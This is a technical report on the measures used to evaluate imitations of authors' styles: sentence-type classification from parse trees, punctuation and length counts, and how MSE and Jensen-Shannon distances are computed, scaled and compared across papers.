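The rules also conflict with the published figures. Every complex or complex-compound sentence contains an SBAR, so the printed rules make each one either loose or periodic. But in Feng and colleagues' sample of Dickens, 45.2 per cent of the sentences are complex or complex-compound, and only 31.0 per cent are loose or periodic. The figures for the other eight authors in their tables conflict with the rules in the same way. The program that produced the figures must have differed from the printed rules, so an evaluator who rebuilds the measure from the paper will get different numbers. Syed and colleagues lost little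 by leaving these two shares out.

### How Feng and colleagues tested the rules

Feng and colleagues tested the algorithm on 20 new sentences of each type, taken from online quizzes for learners of English. It correctly classified all the simple, compound, complex, complex-compound and loose sentences, and 90 per cent of the periodic ones. This is a weak test because quiz sentences are clear examples of their type, and a program that got one sentence in ten wrong would still classify all 20 sentences of a type correctly about 12 per cent of the time.

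Feng and colleagues also tested whether the shares of the sentence types identify a writer. They collected eight papers by each of ten scientists and trained a classifier on the six shares for each document. It named the right author 36 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. Adding five numbers that describe the shape of the trees raised accuracy to 42 per cent. A classifier that used grammatical patterns from the whole tree, still without any words, reached 93 per cent. The sentence types reflect some of an author's style, but most of the identifying information in the trees is in other features.

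### The five authors

Verma and Srinivasan applied the algorithm to ten books by each of five authors. The table gives the results as percentages, and the "other" column is the remainder.

| Author | Simple | Compound | Complex | Complex-compound | Other | Loose | Periodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln | 9 | 21 | 31 | 35 | 4 | 17 | 12 |
| Twain | 18 | 23 | 27 | 28 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| Wilde | 17 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
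| Kipling | 26 | 24 | 25 | 23 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Dickens | 13 | 21 | 30 | 29 | 7 | 16 | 12 |

Syed and colleagues wrote that most of Lincoln's sentences are complex-compound and that Kipling's are "mostly simple sentences". The table supports neither statement. Complex-compound sentences are Lincoln's largest class, but they make up only 35 per cent of his sentences. Simple sentences make up 26 per cent of Kipling's, and his four main classes are almost equal in size. Syed and colleagues may have used different books, but they did not publish their percentages.

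Verma and Srinivasan had made a more careful claim, that Kipling tends towards simple sentences more than the other four do. This is correct, since the next highest share is Twain's 18 per cent. They also wrote that Lincoln has a significantly larger share of loose and periodic sentences. His 29 per cent is well above Kipling's 11 but only one point above Dickens's 28.

The share of compound sentences ranges only from 21 to 24 per cent, so it does little to distinguish these authors. They differ mainly in their shares of simple and complex-compound sentences, partly because longer sentences have more room for clauses. Across the five authors, the correlation between average sentence length and the share of simple sentences is −0.90. It is weaker among Feng and colleagues' novelists. Jane Austen's sentences average 31.4 words and Hardy's 21.5, but their shares of simple sentences are 23.9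 and 25.6 per cent.

Both papers measured Dickens, but their results differ. Feng and colleagues found 26.0 per cent simple sentences in his novels, while Verma and Srinivasan found 13. That gap is as large as the one between Dickens and Kipling in Verma and Srinivasan's table. The two papers also disagree on whether Dickens prefers loose or periodic sentences. Feng and colleagues used only the first 3,000 sentences of each novel, whereas Verma and Srinivasan used ten books, and the two teams may have prepared the texts differently. Whatever the cause, an evaluator should compute the shares of each sentence type for the generated text and the target author with the same program, rather than take the author's shares from an earlier paper.

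### When the parser gets the tree wrong

The rules depend on a correct tree, and parsers make more mistakes on text that differs from the news they were trained on. *Semi-Supervised Methods for Out-of-Domain Dependency Parsing* (2018), a thesis on this problem, describes a parser that scored 90.1 per cent on news and 74.4 per cent on broadcast speech.

Fiction is hard for parsers too. *Investigating Non-local Features for Neural Constituency Parsing* (2021) introduced a test set of hand-parsed sentences from dialogue, an online forum, court judgments, reviews and literature. The literature came from Project Gutenberg, an online library that also supplied the authors for all three evaluations. According to *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (2025), every parser tested, including language models, did much worse on this set than on news. *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation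 Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing* (May 2025) reported a new best average of 88.52 on F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a parser misses phrases or invents them. Results for law and literature were lower, perhaps because of sentence length.

These scores cover whole trees, but the five classes depend on only a small part of each. A parser can misplace several phrases deep in a sentence without changing its class, while a single mistake just below the top can cause a simple sentence to be classified as compound. A parser's F1 score therefore doesn't convert into an error rate for the classes.

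Older English adds to the difficulty, and Syed and colleagues also used the framework to judge imitations of Shakespeare. In *Penn-Helsinki Parsed Corpus of Early Modern English*, Kulick, Ryant and Santorini (2021) trained a parser on English from roughly his period, using a hand-parsed collection of 1.9 million words. They found its trees accurate enough to support searches for particular sentence structures, but recognising direct speech needed more work. The sentence rules are also weak on speech.

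A parser usually produces a tree for generated text even when the text is ungrammatical. In one sample, Syed and colleagues' system rewrote a Wikipedia sentence to begin "If the round is turn for one's point he can be". A parser would probably find a subordinate clause followed by a main clause and call the sentence complex. The original, a sensible statement about rewarding an AI for good behaviour, is also complex, so the syntactic level would give both sentences the same score.

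Some fragments appear only because the experiment cuts the text off at a fixed length. Liu and colleagues, who used the same five classes, had their models write exactly 256 tokens after each prompt, and several of their published samples stop in the middle of a sentence. At about 20 words a sentence, 256 tokens make roughly ten sentences, so about one in ten would be incomplete. This is more than the "other" share of any of the five authors above. An evaluator should drop the unfinished sentence before counting, or the comparison will partly measure where the text stopped.

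### Classifying sentences without rules

A model can also learn the classes directly from labelled examples, without a parse tree. Anuyah and colleagues did this for medical abstracts about lung cancer, using the same five classes but calling the last one "incomplete". Annotators proposed 7,500 sentences, and two experts agreed on the class of 7,269 of them (96.92 per cent). Training used 2,000 of these, 400 from each class, and testing used the other 5,269.

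| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BERT-Large, trained on the 2,000 sentences | 87.68 |
| GPT-4o | 80.30 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 17.71 |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) | 9.24 |

BERT-Large is a language model from 2018 that researchers often adapt to sorting tasks. The two smallest models did no better than guessing. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably score higher.

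The test is probably easier than real text would be, because Anuyah and colleagues discarded the 231 sentences on which the experts disagreed, and their annotators wrote the simple and incomplete sentences themselves instead of taking them from the abstracts. The test also has no dialogue or fiction.

A model with 88 per cent accuracy still puts about one sentence in eight in the wrong class. If the mistakes go in all directions, they partly cancel out in each class's share of the sentences, but if the model regularly mistakes one class for another, the shares shift. Twain and Kipling differ by only 8 percentage points in their share of simple sentences, so a bias of a few points could hide much of the difference between them.

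Rules make such a bias easier to find, because an evaluator can trace a mistake back to the tree. *Automatic Extraction of Clausal Embedding Based on Large-Scale English Text Data* (2025) gives this reason for finding embedded clauses with rules instead of a language model. Larger and newer models have difficulty too. In *Scoring Both Directions* (2026), two recent models translated 998 sentences into a formal notation for their meaning. Opus matched the reference exactly for 1.4 per cent of the sentences and Sonnet for 0.6 per cent, while a program with a hand-written grammar matched it for 50.5 per cent. This is only indirect evidence about sentence types, because choosing one of five classes is far easier than writing this notation, and many of the models' mistakes were plausible alternatives.

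### Different sentences in the same class

Even perfect classification leaves out much of what makes a sentence easy or hard to read. "The dog slept by the fire" and the following sentence are both simple:

"The committee's rejection of the plan for the reorganisation of the city's hospitals caused widespread resentment among senior staff."

The second sentence has one verb and four nouns that name actions or feelings: "rejection", "plan", "reorganisation" and "resentment". Linguists call turning a verb or adjective into a noun "nominalisation". Replacing three of these nouns with verbs gives "The committee rejected the plan to reorganise the city's hospitals, and senior staff resented it." This version is easier to read, but under the five classes its structure is more complicated because it is compound. A dense official report could therefore have a larger share of simple sentences than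 a clear newspaper article on the same subject.

Participial phrases can also add a lot to a sentence without changing its class. "Tom climbed the stairs" is a simple sentence, and so is "Tom climbed the stairs, holding the lamp, counting the steps and cursing the cold." Language models use both constructions more often than human writers do, so both matter for judging generated text.

Parse depth is the number of steps from the top of the parse tree down to a word, and an evaluator can average it over all the words or take the maximum. Feng and colleagues measured it along with the width of the tree and how unevenly its branches divide the sentence. A writer who uses more simple sentences than others can still have deeper trees. Of the four scientists whose figures they published, Lin wrote the shortest sentences (21.0 words on average) and had the largest share of simple ones (50.2 per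 cent), but his trees were the deepest, with an average word 5.9 steps below the top. The scientist with the longest sentences (32.2 words on average) and the smallest share of simple ones (27.9 per cent) had an average depth of 4.8.

Dependency length is the distance in words between a word and the word it depends on grammatically. In "The letter arrived", the distance between the subject "letter" and its verb is 1. In "The letter from my aunt in Leeds arrived", it is 6, so a reader has to remember the subject for longer, although both sentences have only one clause. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, found that studies of machine-written text most often measure syntactic complexity by dependency length. A less common measure is the average length of a T-unit, which is a main clause together with the clauses that depend on it. *Collaborative Storytelling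 and LLM* (2025), a study of generated role-playing games, measured the average distance of each word from the main word of the sentence, and counted relative clauses and noun modifiers. Counting noun modifiers would separate the committee sentence from the one about the dog, because it directly measures how much a writer packs into noun phrases.

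## Measuring punctuation and length

A program can measure surface statistics without seed words or a parser. It counts punctuation marks, words, sentences and paragraphs, then divides one count by another. But the evaluations differ in what they count and what they divide by.

Syed and colleagues use the five measures that Verma and Srinivasan reported: commas, semicolons and colons per sentence, words per sentence, and sentences per paragraph. In *DRAG*, Singh, Garimella and colleagues (2021) built a later system for rewriting text in an author's style. It matched the target's punctuation slightly better than the earlier method. They count six marks per paragraph (commas, semicolons, colons, question marks, exclamation marks and hyphens) and don't measure length. Counting by paragraph suited them because the system scored candidate rewrites one paragraph at a time during training. Liu and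 colleagues went back to counting per sentence but replaced paragraph length with average word length. They don't explain the change, but their 256-token samples would hold only two or three ordinary paragraphs, too few for a stable average.

### One passage, three profiles

This invented passage has 45 words, four sentences and two paragraphs, if "lamp-maker" is one word:

> The old lamp-maker had three rules: buy good oil, trim the wick, and never trust a draught. Tom forgot the third; the lamp went out.
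>
> "Who left the window open?" he cried. Nobody answered, so he went down, closed it, and lit the lamp again.

It contains five commas and one each of semicolon, colon, question mark and hyphen. The three lists turn these counts into three different profiles:

| Measure | Syed and colleagues | Singh and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 1.25 per sentence | 2.5 per paragraph | 1.25 per sentence |
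| Semicolons | 0.25 per sentence | 0.5 per paragraph | 0.25 per sentence |
| Colons | 0.25 per sentence | 0.5 per paragraph | 0.25 per sentence |
| Question marks | – | 0.5 per paragraph | – |
| Exclamation marks | – | 0 | – |
| Hyphens | – | 0.5 per paragraph | – |
| Words per sentence | 11.25 | – | 11.25 |
| Sentences per paragraph | 2 | – | – |
| Letters per word | – | – | 4.0 |

Merging the two paragraphs would double every count in the middle column except the zero, raise sentences per paragraph from 2 to 4, and leave the last column unchanged.

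Dividing by sentences also has a drawback, because long sentences contain more commas, just as they contain more nouns and verbs. The next table adds commas per 100 words to Verma and Srinivasan's figures for their five authors.

| Author | Words per sentence | Commas per sentence | Commas per 100 words | Semicolons per sentence | Sentences per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln | 30.88 | 1.28 | 4.1 | 0.11 | 3.52 |
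| Dickens | 26.77 | 1.42 | 5.3 | 0.19 | 4.53 |
| Twain | 23.22 | 1.14 | 4.9 | 0.31 | 5.59 |
| Wilde | 20.35 | 0.82 | 4.0 | 0.05 | 5.19 |
| Kipling | 19.29 | 0.93 | 4.8 | 0.57 | 5.35 |

Lincoln uses few commas for the length of his sentences. Only Wilde uses fewer per 100 words, and Kipling, who uses far fewer per sentence, uses more per 100 words. Verma and Srinivasan nevertheless wrote that Lincoln's "extensive use of commas" reflects how carefully he structured his political prose. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by counting thirteen types of punctuation mark per 100 words rather than per sentence, with separate counts for hyphens, en dashes and em dashes.

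### Overlap with the other levels

Longer sentences tend to have more clauses, as the five authors' shares of simple sentences showed. Ranking the five by words per sentence gives the same order as ranking them by share of complex-compound sentences, and the correlation between the two measures is 0.96. An imitation whose sentences are too short will therefore usually get the sentence structure wrong as well.

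Comma counts depend on clause order as well as sentence length and structure. "Because the oil had run dry, the lamp went out" has a comma, but "The lamp went out because the oil had run dry" needs none. Both are complex sentences, so the comma count here reflects a difference that the five sentence classes don't.

Singh and colleagues noticed that a semicolon added by their system could change how complex a sentence was. In the lamp-maker passage, replacing the semicolon with a full stop creates a fifth sentence. Words per sentence fall from 11.25 to 9, commas per sentence fall from 1.25 to 1, and sentences per paragraph rise from 2 to 2.5. The change also turns one compound sentence into two simple ones. In the list that counts by paragraph, only the semicolon figure changes.

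Semicolons are less tied to sentence length. Kipling has the shortest sentences of the five authors but by far the most semicolons. In tests of formality, Brooke and colleagues found that word length alone can separate formal words from slang quite well, so including it in the surface level brings in part of the lexical level.

### Whose punctuation it is

The punctuation in a printed book may not be the author's. Mark Twain, one of the five authors above, joked in an 1889 letter that he had ordered a proofreader shot for improving his punctuation.

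Jane Austen, one of Liu and colleagues' ten target authors, is a more serious case. In 2010 the Oxford scholar Kathryn Sutherland argued that the polished punctuation of *Emma* and *Persuasion* is missing from Austen's manuscripts. She concluded that somebody else had been heavily involved between manuscript and print, and suggested William Gifford, who advised Austen's publisher (*Famous style of Jane Austen may not be hers after all*, 2010).

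Language Log's *Austen's alleged failings in style and grammar* complained that news stories about the claim gave hardly any examples of the editing. The Austen scholar Rachel Brownstein, in *Rachel Brownstein on Austen's Style*, called the arguments "more conjectural than decisive". The manuscripts are also unpublished drafts, full of blots and crossings-out, and any writer's drafts are likely to be rougher than the finished book. Whatever Gifford's role was, surface measures still face a problem, because a profile of Austen's novels includes any changes her printers and editors made.

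This matters less for judging an imitation than for describing an author. If a system learns from a printed edition and the evaluator compares its output with the same edition, the comparison is fair, although the system has matched the published text, not necessarily what the author wrote. Mixing editions is riskier, because a difference in commas could come from the publishers' house rules rather than the writer.

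*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that editing by language models changed human texts most in lexical density, the proportion of content words, which fell by about three standard deviations. GPT-OSS 120B altered texts differently from Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) measured how well a language model could guess a writer's native language from an English essay. Correcting the grammar left most of the clues in place, but accuracy fell from 88.9 to 28.7 per cent as editing moved on to fluency and paraphrase. Neither result is specific to punctuation, but editing that can remove signs of a writer's first language can probably change punctuation too.

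### Digitised books, dialogue and lists

Digitising a book can alter its punctuation again. In *Pull out all the stops*, Darmon, Bazzi and colleagues (2019) studied punctuation in nearly 15,000 Project Gutenberg documents. They left out hyphens, en dashes and em dashes because the files did not distinguish them consistently. Singh and colleagues count hyphens in books from the same library. If one file prints a dash as two hyphens and another uses a true dash, their measure will record a difference in style between otherwise identical sentences.

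Stray spaces can also mislead a program. *StylOch at PAN* (2025), which describes a system for classifying texts by style, reports that a feature for extra whitespace can pick up typing mistakes or leftovers from data processing. A cautious evaluator cleans both sets of texts with the same program before counting. For *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025), Hicke and Mimno standardised the punctuation of the novels they studied and removed chapter headings, footnotes and formatting marks by hand.

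Dialogue changes the counts even when the file has no errors. Novelists normally start a new paragraph for each speaker, and speeches are often short, so a chapter of conversation has fewer words per sentence and fewer sentences per paragraph than a chapter of description by the same writer. None of the three lists includes quotation marks, which would show how much dialogue a text has. In Darmon and colleagues' corpus, quotation marks were the only mark whose frequency had two peaks, at about 10 and 25 per cent of all punctuation. The peaks may separate books with little dialogue from books with a lot. The lists also omit brackets, although *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more of them in human writing than in text revised by language models.

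The lists also suit novels better than chat answers. Suppose an answer contains six bullet points of five words each, with no full stops. One program will count them as a single sentence of 30 words, and another as six sentences of five. They may also count as one paragraph or six. None of the three lists includes a rule for this, so the evaluator has to choose a rule and apply it to the human texts too.

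Counts can differ for ordinary prose too. If a program ends a sentence at the question mark in "Who left the window open?", it counts "he cried" as a separate sentence. The average sentence length of the lamp-maker passage then falls from 11.25 words to 9, as it did when the semicolon became a full stop, even though the text is unchanged. Darmon and colleagues counted "don't" as two words, and their software treated "Dr." as a word, so its full stop did not count as punctuation. *CHiPS* (2026), a method for attributing Romanian texts, avoids these decisions by recording where punctuation and spaces fall in the sequence of characters, without dividing the text into words or sentences.

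### What the average hides

The first of these two invented passages keeps its sentences close to the same length:

> Tom carried the lamp up the narrow stairs and set it down on the table beside the open window. The wind came in from the harbour and moved the flame about, so he got up and closed the shutters. Then he sat down with the letter, which he had carried in his coat since Monday, and read it through twice.

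The other does not:

> The lamp went out. Tom, who had carried it up the narrow stairs and set it down beside the open window, felt along the table for the matches and knocked the letter to the floor and heard something stir behind the shutters and stood with his hand on the chair, waiting for it to move. It was only the cat.

Each passage has three sentences, 60 words and three commas, averaging 20 words per sentence. The sentences are 19, 20 and 21 words long in the first passage (standard deviation 0.8) and 4, 51 and 5 in the second (standard deviation 21.9). Any reader would notice the difference, but Syed and colleagues' five measures and Singh and colleagues' six are identical for the two passages. Liu and colleagues' word-length measure differs by only 0.05 letters.

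Writers have long treated variation in sentence length as part of style. Gary Provost's 1985 guide to writing illustrates this with a run of five-word sentences that soon becomes monotonous, followed by sentences of mixed length. An evaluator could measure this variation by adding the standard deviation of sentence length to the profile, or by comparing the whole distribution of sentence lengths.

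Verma and Srinivasan report a standard deviation beside each author's average sentence length. It appears to describe how the average varies from book to book, because values of 3 or 4 words are too small for the variation among sentences within a novel. Wilde's average exceeds Kipling's by about one word, but each author's average varies by about three words between books, so sentence length hardly distinguishes them.

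Sentence length is also hard to summarise, and an average may leave out a good deal. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) reports that the number of words between consecutive punctuation marks follows a discrete Weibull distribution in almost every text. Two numbers define this curve, so they can describe the gaps between marks fairly completely. Sentence lengths follow the same curve in some books but fit it much less well in others, such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. *Universal versus system-specific features of punctuation usage patterns in major Western languages* (2022) examined 240 books in seven languages and found that the curve fitted best when every mark counted equally.

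### How much punctuation reveals about an author

In the largest test of punctuation alone, Darmon and colleagues stripped the words from 14,947 documents by 651 authors, keeping ten kinds of punctuation mark and the number of words between marks. The marks left from the first paragraph of the lamp-maker passage would be a colon, two commas, a full stop, a semicolon and a full stop. The researchers then trained a neural network on 80 per cent of the documents and tested whether it could identify who wrote the rest.

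| Information given to the network | Correct author (%) |
|---|---|
| How often each mark follows each other mark | 62 |
| How often each mark occurs | 36 |
| Number of words between marks | 23 |
| Sentence lengths | 20 |
| All of these and two related measures | 72 |
| None (guessing in proportion to each author's output) | 0.24 |

An accuracy of 72 per cent among 651 candidates is remarkable for text with the words removed. Darmon and colleagues warn repeatedly that editors and publishers may account for some of it. An author's books often share a publisher, so the network could have learned house style along with the author's habits.

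The order of punctuation marks was the most informative feature, but none of the framework's surface lists includes it. The lists use the kinds of information that did worse here, and in less detail, since the framework keeps only the average sentence length while Darmon and colleagues used the full distribution. In their corpus, commas and semicolons also became rarer over the centuries while full stops and quotation marks became more common, so a punctuation profile may partly reflect when a book was written.

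*Experimental Modeling of Writing Styles for Authorship Verification via Punctuation Analysis* (Dillon, Gotelli and Bruzzone, 2025) compares two stories each by Poe, Dickens and Hemingway on nine measures per sentence, including word count, five kinds of punctuation and the number of short and long words. Its program attributes two stories to the same author if their similarity score exceeds 0.60, and it classified every pair correctly. But the margin was narrow, since the two Dickens stories scored 0.62 and one pairing of Poe with Dickens scored 0.58. Six stories are too few to show whether the same threshold would work for other authors.

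Punctuation adds less when words are available. Hicke and Mimno trained language models to recognise 27 novelists from single sentences of 20 to 50 words, and the two largest models were right more than half the time. Removing the punctuation from the test sentences lowered accuracy only slightly, while shuffling the words lowered it far more. The experiment probably understates the value of punctuation, because Hicke and Mimno had already standardised it and a single sentence contains few marks. Removing punctuation barely affected how well the models recognised genre, which suggests that punctuation habits depend more on the writer than on the kind of novel. Darmon and colleagues' results also suggest this, because their network was worse at identifying a document's genre from only 32 options than its author from 651.

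## Turning the measurements into a distance

The framework measures the distance between the generated text's profile and the target author's profile. It uses mean squared error (MSE) for the lexical and surface levels and Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) for the syntactic level.

### The two formulas

For two lists of n numbers, a and b, the MSE is the average of the squared differences:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(a,b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i)^2$$

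Squaring gives large differences extra weight. A gap of 4 on one measure adds as much as gaps of 1 on sixteen measures.

The JSD compares two sets of shares, P and Q, that each add up to 1. It builds on an older measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which has two awkward properties. As *Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2023) notes, it can change when the two sides swap places, and it can be infinite. A short generated text with no sentences in the "other" class would be infinitely far from an author who wrote a few. The JSD avoids this by comparing each side with the average of the two, M:

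$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

The result runs from 0 for identical shares to about 0.693 for shares with no class in common. With base-2 logarithms the maximum is 1.

Syed and colleagues chose the JSD for sentence classes because the five shares form a probability distribution, unlike the surface counts. The lexical scores are a less clear case because each is a two-way split (0.91 literary against 0.09 colloquial, for example), and an evaluator could compute a JSD for each scale.

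The framework reports three separate distances and doesn't combine them. Singh and colleagues needed a single style score to train their system, but their formula is flawed. They added 0.05 to the lexical error and took the reciprocal, did the same for the surface error, and summed the results with a syntactic score that can't exceed 1. At the average errors they report for the finished system, the lexical term is about 12.2 and the surface term 0.16, so word choice would supply over 90 per cent of the total. Their syntactic score can also favour a worse match. With Lincoln as the target, a paragraph made up entirely of complex-compound sentences would score 0.35, while one that matched his proportions of sentence types exactly would score only 0.27.

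### Lincoln against Kipling

Verma and Srinivasan published profiles of Lincoln and Kipling but no distance between the two profiles. The distances in this table were calculated for this report from their rounded figures.

| Level | Lincoln | Kipling | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical (literary, abstract, subjective, formal) | 0.91, 0.71, 0.57, 0.87 | 0.61, 0.39, 0.48, 0.57 | MSE 0.073 |
| Syntactic (simple, compound, complex, complex-compound, other) | 0.09, 0.21, 0.31, 0.35, 0.04 | 0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.23, 0.02 | JSD 0.032 |
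| Surface (commas, semicolons and colons per sentence, sentences per paragraph, words per sentence) | 1.28, 0.11, 0.03, 3.52, 30.88 | 0.93, 0.57, 0.02, 5.35, 19.29 | MSE 27.6 |

At the lexical level, the differences are 0.30, 0.32, 0.09 and 0.30. Their squares add up to 0.2905, and a quarter of that is 0.0726.

At the syntactic level, Lincoln's divergence from the average of the two profiles is 0.0345 and Kipling's is 0.0287, which gives a JSD of 0.0316. Simple sentences account for 68 per cent of it and complex-compound sentences for 20 per cent. The "other" class contributes slightly more than complex sentences, although the two men differ by only 2 percentage points on "other" sentences and by 6 on complex ones. This is because the JSD responds to the ratio between the two shares, and Lincoln's share of "other" sentences is twice Kipling's. An MSE would have given complex sentences nine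 times the weight of "other" ones. Fragments and misread questions therefore have a disproportionate effect on the syntactic score, despite their small numbers.

At the surface level, the squared differences are 0.1225, 0.2116, 0.0001, 3.3489 and 134.3281. They add up to 138.01, and their mean is 27.6. The last value, for sentence length, accounts for 97.3 per cent of the total.

### Why the surface score needs rescaling

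Without rescaling, the surface score almost entirely reflects sentence length. A writer with Lincoln's sentence and paragraph lengths but Kipling's punctuation would be only 0.07 away from Lincoln. A writer with Lincoln's punctuation and paragraph lengths but sentences one word shorter would be 0.2 away. This is because sentence lengths are in the tens, colons per sentence are in the hundredths, and the MSE gives a difference of 1 the same weight on every measure.

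The lexical level in Liu and colleagues has the same problem, since most of its measures are counts per sentence. They report lexical and surface errors for ten authors and four methods of imitation. The correlation between the two errors is 0.99 across those 40 pairs, and remains 0.99 without Vernon Lee, whose errors are by far the largest, so the two columns give nearly the same information.

In *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution*, Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2017) treat choosing features, scaling them and choosing a distance as separate decisions. Descriptions of this framework cover the features and the distance but not the scaling.

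Stylometry has a standard remedy. Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002, compares how often two texts use the most common words. It first turns each word's frequency p into a z-score, by subtracting the word's average frequency μ in a reference corpus and dividing by the standard deviation σ. Delta is the average absolute difference between the z-scores of one text (z) and those of the other (z′):

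$$\Delta=\frac{|z_1-z'_1|+|z_2-z'_2|+\dots+|z_n-z'_n|}{n},\qquad z_i=\frac{p_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Pronin and Kazartsev (2026) point out in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* that the averages cancel when one z-score is subtracted from the other, which leaves the difference between the two measurements divided by the standard deviation. The same division works for the surface measures. The next table uses Verma and Srinivasan's five authors as the reference corpus.

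| Measure | Lincoln–Kipling difference | Share of unscaled MSE | Standard deviation, five authors | Scaled difference | Share of scaled MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas per sentence | 0.35 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 1.4 | 11% |
| Semicolons per sentence | 0.46 | 0.2% | 0.21 | 2.2 | 28% |
| Colons per sentence | 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.03 | 0.4 | 1% |
| Sentences per paragraph | 1.83 | 2.4% | 0.83 | 2.2 | 27% |
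| Words per sentence | 11.59 | 97.3% | 4.77 | 2.4 | 33% |

The five scaled differences average 1.73, which is a Delta for the surface level. With scaling, Kipling's semicolons count almost as much as Lincoln's long sentences.

One drawback of scaling is that the result depends on the reference corpus. Leaving Kipling out lowers the standard deviation for semicolons from 0.21 to 0.11 and raises the scaled difference between him and Lincoln from 2.2 to 4.1. If the corpus contains only the two profiles being compared, every scaled difference comes out as 1.41, whatever the original difference was. Pronin and Kazartsev suggest limiting the corpus to one period or genre, or to works by the writers being compared, which requires many separate texts by each. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges differences on measures that hardly vary. Among these five authors, one extra colon in every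 37 sentences counts as much as 4.8 extra words in every sentence.

Delta has several variants. Quadratic Delta squares the scaled differences, so an MSE on z-scores is essentially the same measure. Cosine Delta compares the directions in which two texts depart from the average and ignores how far they depart. Pronin and Kazartsev built a Jensen-Shannon Delta, which divides each word frequency by its standard deviation, rescales the results to add up to 1, and applies the JSD. They tested all of these on novels in English, French and German and on 639 Russian works by 89 authors. The Jensen-Shannon version matched or beat Burrows's original, while Cosine Delta and a new measure based on word ranks did best. Both worked well with between 500 and 2,000 of the most frequent words. Word lists of that size describe a text in far more detail than five punctuation and length counts, and they include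 the function words that the framework leaves out.

### Why scores from different papers don't compare

Syed and colleagues report surface errors of 0.31 to 0.46, far below the 27.6 between Lincoln and Kipling and probably too low to come from raw counts. One of their baselines, GPT-2 without fine-tuning, was given only a prompt, so its writing didn't depend on the target author. The ten targets include Kipling and Dickens, whose sentences average 19.29 and 26.77 words in Verma and Srinivasan's table. Whatever the baseline's average sentence length, it must differ from at least one of theirs by 3.74 words or more. With raw counts, the errors for Kipling and Dickens alone would bring the ten-author average to at least 0.56, even if the baseline matched the other eight perfectly, but its reported averages are 0.42 to 0.46. Unless they measured very different books from Verma and Srinivasan,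 Syed and colleagues must have rescaled the counts, but they don't describe how.

Their lexical errors, by contrast, seem too large. They run from 0.28 to 0.49, about four to seven times the distance between Lincoln and Kipling. On Verma and Srinivasan's scales, the text least like Kipling would use only colloquial, abstract, subjective and informal words, and its error would be 0.33. Syed and colleagues' best system, which they trained to imitate each author, averaged between 0.29 and 0.34 when it rewrote reviews, passages by Mark Twain and a Wikipedia article. It is hard to believe that its imitations were nearly as unlike their targets as any text could be. If the lexical scores were rescaled, that would also explain these errors, and the similar size of the lexical and surface errors suggests that they were.

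Liu and colleagues' lexical errors go up to 15.3, which is possible only because they count words instead of computing shares. Singh and colleagues report the square root of the MSE. They also had to rebuild the system of Syed and colleagues themselves, because its code was not public, and they tested it on the same collection of reviews:

| | Lexical | Surface | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syed and colleagues' own result | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
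| Singh and colleagues' rebuilt version | 0.174 | 2.56 | 0.121 |

Squaring the second row's lexical and surface figures gives about 0.03 and 6.6, so the lexical error is about a tenth of the original and the surface error is about 21 times the original. The two papers used different target authors and feature lists, so the figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the system.

Even the JSD varies, because several formulas go by similar names. Lincoln and Kipling can be any of these distances apart:

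| Formula | Result |
|---|---|
| JSD with natural logarithms | 0.032 |
| JSD with base-2 logarithms | 0.046 |
| Square root of the JSD, natural logarithms | 0.178 |
| Square root of the JSD, base-2 logarithms | 0.214 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence in both directions, added together | 0.262 |

The square root is popular because it is a true distance in the mathematical sense, which means, among other things, that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The "jensenshannon" function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns the square root. A user of an R package complained on GitHub that the package's "distance" was the plain divergence and didn't match SciPy's result. SciPy also rescales any list that doesn't add up to 1, which could hide a mistake such as including the shares of loose and periodic sentences.

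Syed and colleagues call the JSD "symmetric KL divergence", a name that often refers to the last formula in the table. Their best system scored 0.19 to 0.22 at the syntactic level. If those scores are plain JSDs in natural units, the error is very large. A text 0.19 away from Kipling, with the other sentence classes in the same proportions to one another as in his, would have about 85 per cent simple sentences, compared with his 26 per cent. If the scores are square roots of the JSD, the imitations were about as far from their targets as Lincoln is from Kipling. That is easier to believe, but it is still not a close match.

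### The human baseline

A distance of 0.2 means little without a human baseline, which is the distance between two samples of the target author's own writing. Syed and colleagues, Singh and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all omit this baseline, so they can rank systems against each other but can't say whether the best one is close to the author.

Schoch, Du and Ji (2021) used a fixed threshold instead. In *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets*, they computed a JSD for each linguistic feature in six datasets and treated values of 0.075 or more as large, without explaining why they chose that number. They applied the threshold to single features, not to the five sentence classes. If an evaluator used it for the classes, the JSD between Lincoln and Kipling would fall below it with either logarithm.

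Verma and Srinivasan's table is enough to estimate a baseline for the surface level. Their standard deviations for sentence and paragraph length seem to describe the variation between an author's books. If so, the expected squared difference between two of the author's books is twice the square of the standard deviation, and the expected squared difference between the averages of two sets of ten books is a tenth of that. The estimates in the next table are slightly too low because they leave out punctuation, for which there are no standard deviations.

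| Texts compared | Surface MSE |
|---|---|
| Lincoln and Kipling, ten books each | 27.6 |
| Wilde and Kipling, ten books each | 0.29 |
| Two sets of ten books by Lincoln | about 0.7 |
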